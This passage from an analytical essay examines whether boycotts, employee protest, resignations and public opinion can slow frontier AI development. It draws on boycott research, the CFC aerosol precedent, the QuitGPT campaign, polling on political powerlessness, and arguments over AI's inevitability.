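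The strength of the objection also depends on the rule. A requirement to test models before release might delay a company by weeks, while a national ban on new data centres could delay it by years. An agreement that bound both countries would largely avoid the problem, which is why Randall Forsberg's proposed nuclear freeze included the Soviet Union. The employees who signed the July letter also asked for an international effort. A city charter amendment can't commit China to anything, so people who want such an agreement have to take their demands to the federal government.

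## Do choices as a consumer or an employee make a difference?

Citizens can also put pressure on AI companies without going through the government, by refusing to buy from them or work for them. But an AI company has millions of customers and can usually replace an employee, so it may not notice when one person leaves.

### Lost sales and bad publicity

A boycott can hurt a company in two ways. Customers may stop buying, which King (2011) calls market disruption in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*. News coverage of the boycott may also damage the company's reputation, even if nobody stops buying. King calls this mediated disruption because it works through third parties such as newspapers.

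Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University, studied 133 American boycotts that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005 and that targeted 177 companies. The typical boycott had little effect on sales, according to Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, but CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists* (2021) reports that activists won some concession in about one case in four. Media attention mattered more than the number of petition signatures. Companies also gave in more often when their sales or reputation had already fallen. The Kellogg School of Management says that a target's share price fell by an average of 0.5 per cent after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage if the boycott lasted.

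The one-in-four figure is probably too high for boycotts in general, because the study included only those covered by a national newspaper. A concession can also be small, and a company worried about its reputation may try to repair it without changing the practice being boycotted. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 boycotts and found that the targeted companies responded by publicising more of their good works. An AI company could likewise announce a safety fund without delaying the training of its next model.

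Some boycotts cut sales. When American conservatives stopped buying Bud Light in 2023 over a promotion with a transgender influencer, sales also fell in Democratic counties, and the decline there grew over time. The likely reason, according to the Harvard Business Review, was that shops and distributors had given the beer less shelf space. More recent research, summarised in Raconteur (2025), finds that boycotts affect sales only briefly. A beer brand is also unusually easy to give up, since drinkers can buy a similar beer from the same shelf.

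### How Americans gave up aerosol sprays

The best historical case of consumers acting against a global danger began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were damaging the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Many spray cans used CFCs as a propellant. The average American household had 30 to 40 spray cans when Molina began this work, according to National Geographic (2013).

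The federal government took four years to act. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that in June 1975 Johnson Wax (now SC Johnson), the country's fifth-largest aerosol maker, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays. By SC Johnson's own account, one industry executive urged it to wait for a longer study rather than act on "emotion". In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the theory but advised the government to delay regulation, by no more than two years according to Time's *Ozone Alert*. Federal agencies ordered a ban in March 1978, which started to take effect that October. By then many manufacturers had switched. Aerosols released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 but only about 300 million in 1977, a fall of 41 per cent, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins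 October 15* (1978).

Shoppers' choices don't account for all of that fall. Oregon had passed its law, and from October 1976 manufacturers knew a national ban was likely, so some would have switched even if customers hadn't cared. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of regulation from that of consumer choice. But Johnson Wax acted more than a year before the federal agencies proposed anything, and because it sold household products under its own name, it had good reason to care what households thought.

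Giving up the sprays was easy. A shopper could see which deodorant came in a spray can and buy a stick or a pump instead. The substitutes were often cheaper. According to the CPSC, the federal consumer safety agency, the agencies planning the ban estimated that it would cost the aerosol industry $169 million to $267 million a year for four years but save consumers $58 million to $240 million. A pump released no CFCs, so each switch eliminated that product's contribution to the problem.

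Even so, consumers could not end CFC use on their own. Refrigerators and air conditioners also used CFCs, and few people could choose one that didn't. Those uses kept growing. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving production of certain CFCs by 1998 (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, 1993). Consumers had given governments some time to act, and their experience with sprays made it harder to argue that people could not live without CFCs.

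Like a CFC spray can, a chatbot is a visible product with a brand name, and cancelling a subscription takes a minute. But someone who leaves ChatGPT for Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini is still using or paying for a frontier AI company's product, as if she had replaced one CFC spray with another. She could avoid these companies by running a small model on her own laptop or doing the work herself, but either may take far more effort than switching to a pump spray or stick deodorant did. Much AI is also hidden from consumers, like the gas in a refrigerator. A bank's customer, for example, rarely knows which company's model answered his question.

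### What a cancelled subscription costs

A common price for a chatbot subscription is $20 a month. For one subscriber, and then for a million:

*$20 × 12 = $240 a year*

*$240 × 1,000,000 = $240 million a year*

At the end of November 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Then:

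*$240 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.48 per cent*

A million cancellations would therefore cost OpenAI less than two days' revenue a year. About 21 million people, roughly one in five of its paying customers, would have to cancel to reduce its revenue by a tenth. OpenAI had about 100 million paying customers in the autumn, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). They made up only 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses a little advertising revenue but also saves the cost of answering that user's questions.

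A single cancellation still has some value. If a company buys chips roughly in proportion to its revenue, each lost $240 slightly reduces what it can spend on them, and by the threshold argument a rare cancellation might tip a larger decision. But OpenAI spends more than it earns. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors pay for much of the training, so a boycott would do more damage if it persuaded them that customers were turning against the company. A fall of 0.5 per cent, the average King found, would take about $6 billion off that valuation, 25 times the yearly revenue from a million subscribers. The companies King studied mostly sold more ordinary things, though, and investors who expect AI to transform the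 economy may ignore a week of bad headlines.

Business customers now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). This weakens household boycotts but gives some ordinary citizens more influence at work than they have at home. A purchasing manager who chooses software for 5,000 colleagues, at the same $20 a month each, controls $1.2 million a year in spending. She could ask suppliers whether outsiders test their models before release, and a salesman who might lose the contract would have a reason to pass the question on.

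### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

In early February 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT spread through Reddit and Instagram, asking people to cancel ChatGPT on political and ethical grounds (Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026)). The campaign gained a much larger cause at the end of the month, when OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War after Anthropic had declined to make one.

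*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from the data firm Sensor Tower showing that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February at nearly four times the previous day's rate. The number of Americans using the app that day fell by 13 per cent from Friday. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart, and on 2 March Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. But ChatGPT's American daily users were only 2 per cent below their level of a week earlier, and the extra uninstalls were few compared with the number of people who kept the app.

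The organisers' totals are harder to interpret. Tom's Guide published *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026), and by early March the campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026). If all 2.5 million signatories had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or 1.2 per cent of its revenue at November's rate. But many must have had free accounts, and some presumably signed but kept using ChatGPT.

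Claude kept at least part of what it gained. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 4 per cent in February to 10 per cent in March. In surveys of American adults by the research group Epoch AI, 3.0 per cent had used Claude in the past week in early March, 4.4 per cent in mid-March and 4.3 per cent in early April. Fewer than a hundred people in each survey used Claude, so the rise may be partly due to chance, and Epoch AI did not attribute it to the boycott. Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March, then slipped from 2.91 to 2.66 per cent by April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* (2026).

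A lasting effect on ChatGPT is difficult to find. Its American market share fell to 38.7 per cent in March, but it had already dropped from 57 per cent in August to 42 per cent in February, mostly because people were taking up Gemini, according to Apptopia's February figures. Reuters (2026) reported that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users worldwide in May. OpenAI's business customers and its new models then mattered far more to its revenue, which rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters.

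Most of the people who took up Claude seem to have kept using ChatGPT as well. According to the same Reuters report, Americans who had ChatGPT and installed Claude in the first quarter of 2026 were spending only 5 per cent less time on ChatGPT a month later. A few may have quit ChatGPT entirely, and some had installed Claude before the Pentagon deal, but this is still a poor result for a campaign that asked people to delete ChatGPT.

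Moving customers to a rival might reduce catastrophic risk if the rival is more careful and other companies learn that caution attracts customers. The Pentagon dispute gave some support to this idea, because Anthropic refused a contract and gained customers. But those customers were rewarding its position on military work, and Anthropic uses its revenue, about $17 billion in the third quarter, to train its own frontier models. A boycott meant to reduce catastrophic risk would need a demand that any of the companies could meet, such as independent testing before release, whereas QuitGPT only asked people to leave OpenAI.

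### Staff who object

AI companies find it much harder to replace a skilled researcher than a subscriber. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, and within days it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. If 4,000 customers had each stopped spending $240 a year, Google would have lost less than $1 million a year and probably would not have known the reason.

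The staff changed what Google did, but they had less effect on military AI, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025, when its leaders were more eager for such work and its staff had less bargaining power.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) had far more senior support. Its website lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signatories, so it is hard to describe the letter as a protest by workers against their bosses. The signatories also asked for less than the letter's reputation suggests. They wanted tools for slowing AI down but did not call for anyone to use them yet. That wording let people with different views sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports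 that one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

*Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. They gave up little by agreeing, because the letter left the next step to the government. The letter did affect how politicians talked. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, offered to invite the largest AI companies to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". Two days earlier President Trump, whose government the signatories had addressed, had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" (The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*).

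OpenAI's staff got a more definite result when they objected to Greg Brockman's planned second donation to Leading the Future. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from internal messages. By the start of October, Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give the $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). About 104,000 subscribers would have to cancel for a year to deprive OpenAI of the same amount. The network's poor publicity may also have influenced Brockman, and having no plans to donate is not a promise. But the conditions for a protest were about as favourable as they get, because Brockman needed these colleagues every day and could reverse the decision by himself.

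### One resignation

Jacob Coxon had even less seniority than most of the letter's signatories. He was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months, and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. He wrote in a post that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by 9 September, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026).

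Coxon's timing helped make him believable. Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and he left two months before that, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. (He still owned shares in OpenAI.) *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger's agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled junior employee. However, Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he feared what the race would make it do.

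Other people had resigned over safety with much less effect. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superintelligence, left in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to products (Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026)). He was far better known in the field than Coxon, and the companies sped up anyway. By September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, journalists and politicians were looking for someone to explain how worried to be. Someone who resigns now is more likely to have as little effect as Leike, or to get no public notice, than to reach 115 million views.

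### Whether to leave or stay

In October, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter on the news site Transformer asking staff who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies (Bengio, 2026). He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main aim of releasing the next model. He admitted that he had once played down similar warnings because he loved his own work. He was also recruiting for his non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The Canadian and German governments had just committed more than $200 million to it.

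Bengio accepted that there were real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks. The other main argument for staying is that a company will replace a cautious employee with a less cautious one. Whether that is a good argument depends on the replacement. Imagine a safety researcher who finds ten serious faults in her company's models each year, and a successor who would find eight:

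*faults missed because she left = 10 − 8 = 2 a year*

She should leave if she could do more good elsewhere than by finding those two faults. If her successor would find only two, eight would go undetected, so she would need a much better alternative to justify leaving. Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project made no apparent difference to the bomb, which suggests that his colleagues could do the work without him.

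The same argument is much weaker for someone who makes models more powerful, as Coxon did. If a replacement would do that work equally well, the researcher who stays keeps his salary but doesn't make the company safer. He might still use his position to argue for caution, but then the case for staying depends on whether anyone listens, and he ought to be able to name a decision he changed.

Many people at Anthropic apparently reason about the whole company in this way. Coxon wrote, in posts translated in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's report *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that they understand the risks but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. Bengio rejected this argument, noting that each American company believes it alone would use the technology morally. They can't all be right, but one of them could be. If the most careful company lost its best staff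 while the others kept theirs, the least careful might take the lead. A coordinated departure from all the companies would avoid this problem but would be extremely hard to organise.

People who leave one AI company may move to a competitor. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, much as the boycotters moved from ChatGPT to Claude. Joe Benton, who quit Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, went instead to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety. An outside evaluator can publish what an employee would have to keep confidential, but depends on the companies for access.

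Staff can also threaten to leave together unless the company changes course. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees said they might move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. No boycott or letter about AI has worked so quickly, but nobody has organised a comparable threat over safety. The OpenAI employees were acting to restore a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted to be candid with it, and many of them stood to gain from a share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt.

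Bengio thinks fatalism is one reason. He quoted Coxon's description of former colleagues who had "accepted that the whole race is happening" and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. If that description is accurate, some of the people with the most influence over AI feel much as Ron Theusch does about his truck. They may also have less time than he does to use their influence. The July letter's signatories warned that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and once a company has done that, its researchers can put little pressure on it by resigning.

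## How powerless do people feel, and are they right?

Bengio bases his claim that AI companies' employees are fatalistic on one former employee's description of his colleagues. There is much more evidence about the general public because polling firms now regularly ask about AI, but most of their questions are not about political influence.

### Control over AI in one's own life

In June 2025 Pew Research Center asked Americans how much control they had over "whether AI is used in their lives" (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Not too much or none was the answer of 57 per cent, while 30 per cent said some and 13 per cent said a great deal or quite a bit. When asked whether they would like more control, 61 per cent said yes, 6 points more than in 2024, and 17 per cent said they were comfortable with the control they had.

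The 57 per cent figure comes from a question about people's control over AI in their own lives, so it is a poor measure of political powerlessness. A job applicant can't stop an employer from using AI to sort applications, so he would truthfully report having little control even if Congress did whatever voters asked. A retired farmer who never uses a computer might report a great deal of control, but she has no more influence than he does over whether a company trains a dangerous model, and avoiding AI would not protect her from a catastrophe.

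People can want more control without wanting less AI. In the same survey, 73 per cent were willing to let AI help them at least a little with daily activities, and 61 per cent wanted more control. Those shares add up to 134 per cent, so at least 34 per cent of respondents must have held both views.

### Confidence in the government

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, that share fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats.

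Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, so many people were probably rating the party in power. If they had been judging something more permanent, such as Congress's ability to understand software, opinion in both parties should have moved in the same direction. Ron Theusch's feeling that he can't control AI seems different, because he didn't suggest that another president would change it.

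Distrust of both parties may be closer to what he feels. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of the 2,140 adults polled between 24 and 28 September trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. Confidence was already low in 2023, when only 39 per cent told Fox News they were confident the federal government could regulate AI properly, and 36 per cent said so in January 2026 (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

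Confidence that a government can regulate AI is different from external efficacy, the belief that the government responds to what citizens ask for. Officials might listen to the public and still write useless rules because they don't understand the technology, and letters from voters would do little to improve their understanding.

Many Americans also want more regulation than they are getting. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 per cent of Republicans. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, 74 per cent thought the government wasn't doing enough, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. People who give this answer may believe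 that politicians ignore people like them, or may just think politicians haven't got round to regulating AI yet.

### The polls of autumn 2026

More polls followed the warnings from AI researchers and executives in September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55 per cent of 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought slowing AI down would be good, and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. Asked which was more important, 73 per cent chose safe and responsible development and 23 per cent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

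CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults with YouGov between 16 and 18 September. Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI completely. People can want both safety and a lead over China, but answers to the Reuters/Ipsos question show that most would give up the lead first.

In another autumn poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65 per cent of it eliminating many jobs, compared with 33 per cent who saw a high risk of it causing human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). These polls measure what people want and fear, but not whether they think they can do anything about it.

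### Having a say

The survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) came closer to asking about political influence. Researchers asked 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024 whether current decisions about AI represented their views and values. Half said no and 27 per cent said yes. Older people felt less represented, with 57 per cent of those aged 65 to 74 saying no, compared with 40 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. But these answers don't show whether people feel powerless, because someone who feels unrepresented may still be confident that she could change that by joining a campaign, and people can feel well represented by decisions they had no part in.

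Other British polls suggest that people think others hold the power over AI. In a 2023 poll for PoliticsHome, 55 per cent of 2,060 people said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. *UK AI Compass*, a more recent YouGov survey of 2,911 adults, found that 80 per cent did not trust the government to manage AI and 85 per cent wanted it to take stronger action. Diffusion, the organisation behind the survey, is plainly trying to persuade politicians, so its summary may favour the most striking answers. One participant, a former teacher in Lancashire called Diane, said of AI, "It's for those people up there. It's not for us."

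The Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about their influence over decisions in their communities, though not over AI policy. Of these, 48.7 per cent said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would not change anything. The project recruited participants online, and two-thirds were under 35, so they don't represent any country's population.

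Most people may well feel politically powerless over AI, but that is an inference from answers to other questions. Nobody seems to have asked a large national sample whether people like them can influence what the government does about AI. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used almost the standard question on external efficacy, which a pollster could easily ask about AI. It asked only 72 people about their city councils, of whom 39 agreed that officials care what people like them think and 26 disagreed.

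Internal efficacy, the belief that one understands politics well enough to take part, may be rising. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of Americans said in August that they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 per cent in late 2024. Researchers also tested them on 12 statements about AI and found a gap between what people knew and what they thought they knew. This overconfidence could still make someone more willing to question a candidate about AI.

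### Does the government ignore them?

Americans who think Washington ignores them on AI have some evidence for this. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law to slow AI, although most voters had wanted slower development for years. Governments that ask for opinions don't necessarily use them either. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how several governments had invited public comments on AI policy and whether they showed that they had used them. According to its subtitle, policymakers "are not really listening to Citizen Concerns about AI". The paper also notes that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it.

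The belief that politicians never listen to people like oneself may be accurate about Congress, but it is much less accurate about local government. In Piqua, Ohio, for example, voters removed three city commissioners over a data centre.

### Misjudging other people

People can also underestimate their influence because they don't realise how many others agree with them. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view but think that most of the others don't. The best-known recent example comes from *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, in which Andre and colleagues found that people underestimate how many others would give money to fight climate change. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) also cites a study that found that Americans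 underestimate support for popular climate policies by nearly half.

Such a mistake can sustain itself. Suppose that 64 of 100 neighbours want limits on a data centre, but each thinks only 40 do. If each would sign a petition only when she expects a majority to agree, nobody signs. The neighbours then take the empty petition as proof that few people care.

No comparable study of AI policy seems to exist, so it is unclear whether people make this mistake about AI. They might, because *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* cites earlier research showing that people often believe few others share their concerns, and that they overestimate how divided the public is. People who expect AI to divide Americans as much as immigration does would greatly overestimate the division, since 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans in the Rutgers survey wanted strict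 regulation. On the other hand, people may be less likely to make the mistake about a slowdown, because polls showing support for one make headlines, and 69 per cent of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies themselves were calling for one.

People can also overestimate how many others will act. About one American adult in 7,000 had asked Congress through ControlAI to prohibit superintelligence, far fewer than tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. A woman who learns that most of her neighbours agree with her might therefore expect far too many of them to come to a meeting. One of the climate studies found that people both underestimate and overestimate public engagement. Congressional aides also misjudge what their constituents want, so politicians are no better informed.

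### The argument that AI cannot be stopped

Theusch also made a claim about the technology itself, that AI is "going to evolve". If he means that AI will advance whatever anyone does, his neighbours' opinions don't matter. It is unclear how many people believe this. The headline of Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* is about readers who think it is too late to stop AI, but 46 per cent of the more than 1,700 people who chose to answer its poll wanted development to stop immediately.

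One can argue that AI is inevitable without treating technology as a force of nature, by showing that everyone who could stop it has a reason not to. A company that pauses may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and a government that restrains its companies may fall behind another country. In *Man versus machine in the age of AI*, an Arab News column, Chebaro writes that one country's slowdown is another's chance to catch up. He thinks governments will press ahead because of the risks rather than despite them. He also calls the industry too big to slow down, since a stall would upset the long-term plans behind a construction boom.

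Falling costs make the argument harder to answer. Suppose that training a dangerous model costs $1 billion today and that the cost falls by two-thirds every year. Then:

*cost after five years = $1,000,000,000 × (1/3)⁵ ≈ $4.1 million*

Governments could watch the few companies able to spend $1 billion, but thousands of organisations can spend $4 million. Even if the US and China agreed to a ban and enforced it perfectly on their largest companies, the ban might fail within a few years.

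### Replies about rivalry

Katja Grace of AI Impacts answered several of these points in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that the winner of the race to build AI would die along with the loser if it couldn't control what it built, so the race need not work like an ordinary arms race, in which each side is better off with more weapons whatever the other does.

A made-up calculation shows when this matters. Suppose that a country values a future in which it leads in AI at 100, one in which its rival leads at 60, and a catastrophe at 0. If it holds back, the rival takes its time and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it races, each side has an even chance of leading, which is worth 80 on average, but haste raises the risk to 20 per cent:

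*value of holding back = 0.9 × 60 = 54*

*value of racing = 0.8 × 80 = 64*

The country should race. But if haste raised the risk to 40 per cent, racing would be worth only 0.6 × 80 = 48, and holding back would be better even without an agreement. The two options are equally good at a risk of 32.5 per cent, so a government that came to believe the risk was higher than that would have a selfish reason to stop.

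The result also depends on how much the country fears its rival. If it valued a future led by the rival at only 20, racing would be worth 36 and holding back 18, even with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. Grace's point is convincing against the claim that rivalry always forces countries to race, but it is less reassuring about governments that think the danger is small or would accept almost any risk to avoid losing.

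Rivals have also limited weapons before. In a social media thread, Thierry (2026) points out that President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. In 1995 China and other major powers agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, although China had been marketing one. These examples show that an arms race can stop earlier than predicted. But nine nuclear-armed states are enough for a catastrophe, and armies that gave up blinding lasers still had many other weapons. Governments would find it harder to give up AI, which could bring wealth as well as military power.

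Stephanie Stewart, the science teacher in Utah, objected to the China argument on moral grounds. She told the Associated Press, in a report published by the Los Angeles Times, that she didn't see why the United States couldn't be "more humane about it" just because China was building AI too. Her objection doesn't show that restraint would be safe, but the United States can choose whether to match China.

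### Replies about technology and cost

Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) accepts that this view has some uses, because physical limits and energy supply do constrain what AI can become. Its main criticism is that determinism understates how institutions and interests shape technology, and so overlooks moments when individuals or groups could change technology's course. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was one such moment, because no law of physics determined whether the company released the model.

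Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help bring it about. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher, 2025) argues that people who are convinced AI will transform society create competitive pressure to develop it first. If each company races because it assumes the others will, the race depends partly on what companies believe about one another. A credible commitment from the others not to race could change a company's decision even if the technology stayed the same.

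The strongest reply about cost comes from TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence*, which argues that governments could stop people training models by restricting the supply of chips, even though nobody can stop them writing code. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine that is crucial for producing the most advanced chips. Restrictions wouldn't work forever if costs kept falling by two-thirds a year, but they might slow the research and chip improvements that cause some of that fall.

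Most people are not asking for a permanent ban on AI. Even if such a ban would fail, governments might still be able to require safety tests or delay the next model by six months.

### Who gains from the claim

Companies have an interest in persuading people that resistance is pointless. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that industry witnesses at the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 often suggested its development was unavoidable. William Dally, a senior vice-president of the chip company NVIDIA, said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone could get the algorithms. Many algorithms are public, but training a powerful model also takes a great many chips, which NVIDIA sells.

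The claim also suits politicians. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued at the hearings that pausing AI was not feasible, and according to the study, assuming a technology is inevitable makes legislating easier. Voters are unlikely to blame a senator for not stopping a technology they consider inevitable.

Executives often present technical advance as inevitable and promise that it will bring prosperity. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which analyses their writings, argues that together these claims help to justify huge investments and can make calls for caution look like opposition to progress. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the industry for treating technical advance almost as a law of nature. The journalist Amy Westervelt (2026) makes a similar point about climate policy in *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, where she writes that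 the people who call reliance on carbon capture inevitable often have a vested interest in making it so.

Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false, and some people who say that AI is unstoppable gain nothing from saying so. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that some of AI's academic critics regard reform as futile. Executives might also profit from saying that AI can be slowed. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, TechCentral.ie's columnist observed that it would suit established companies by keeping challengers away. The arguments about rivalry, cost and chips therefore have to be judged on their merits.

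### "I cannot" and "nobody can"

Even if Theusch can't stop AI by himself, it doesn't follow that nobody can. Piqua's voters removed their commissioners together, though no single voter could have. But if nobody could affect AI, then Theusch couldn't either.

People who say that AI can't be stopped may mean different things. One may think that no government could slow it down, which is fatalism about the technology. Another may think that governments could but never will, because they don't listen. A third may think that governments will listen only if millions of people press them, and doubt that enough people will. A fourth may expect a large movement to succeed but think it will do just as well without her. Evidence about chips would be relevant to the first person but not to the fourth, who needs to know whether one more person makes any difference.

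Who is speaking also matters. When Theusch says that AI is going to evolve, he is describing something he can do little about, but a senator who says that a pause isn't feasible is partly predicting how he and his colleagues will vote. If enough of them believe a pause isn't feasible, there won't be one.

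## Does feeling powerless stop people from acting?

Research on health warnings and research on protest both suggest that people who feel powerless are less likely to act, though the reasons differ. A senator who thinks a pause on AI isn't feasible can vote against one, but a truck driver's belief that it isn't feasible matters mainly if it changes what he does as a citizen.

### Fear without a remedy

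In 1975 the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory to explain when a frightening message leads people to protect themselves. In the version he published in 1983, people judge both how bad the threat is and how well they could cope with it:

*threat appraisal = severity + likelihood of being harmed − rewards of carrying on as before*

*coping appraisal = effectiveness of the response + confidence in carrying it out − cost of the response*

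A smoker is most likely to quit if he thinks lung cancer is deadly, expects to get it, believes that quitting would prevent it and feels able to quit. Enjoying cigarettes and dreading withdrawal both make him less likely to quit. The formulas show only whether each factor raises or lowers the chance of quitting, since nobody can measure the pleasure of smoking and the severity of cancer in the same units.

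Rogers's theory implies that a smoker who feels unable to quit will keep smoking, but it explains less about how he handles his fear. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, addressed that question in 1992 with the extended parallel process model. Suppose a woman reads that AI might kill everyone. She first judges whether the danger is serious and whether it could affect her. If she thinks it trivial or far-fetched, she stops there and feels no fear. If she takes it seriously, she becomes afraid, which leads her to ask whether anything would help and whether she could do it. If she answers yes to both, she tries to control the danger, perhaps by writing to her senator. If not, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid news about AI, decide that the experts are exaggerating, or get angry with whoever frightened her.

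Witte's model implies that a bigger threat makes confident people more active and people who see no remedy less active. The evidence for the second effect is weak. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments with frightening messages, mostly about health. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, but the paper found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired.

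Catastrophic risks also differ from smoking in how much one person can do alone. A smoker who quits lowers his own risk even if nobody else does. A woman who writes to her senator about one of these risks can't protect herself that way, because the result depends on Congress, AI companies and other countries. Under Witte's model, catastrophic risks should therefore produce a great deal of denial.

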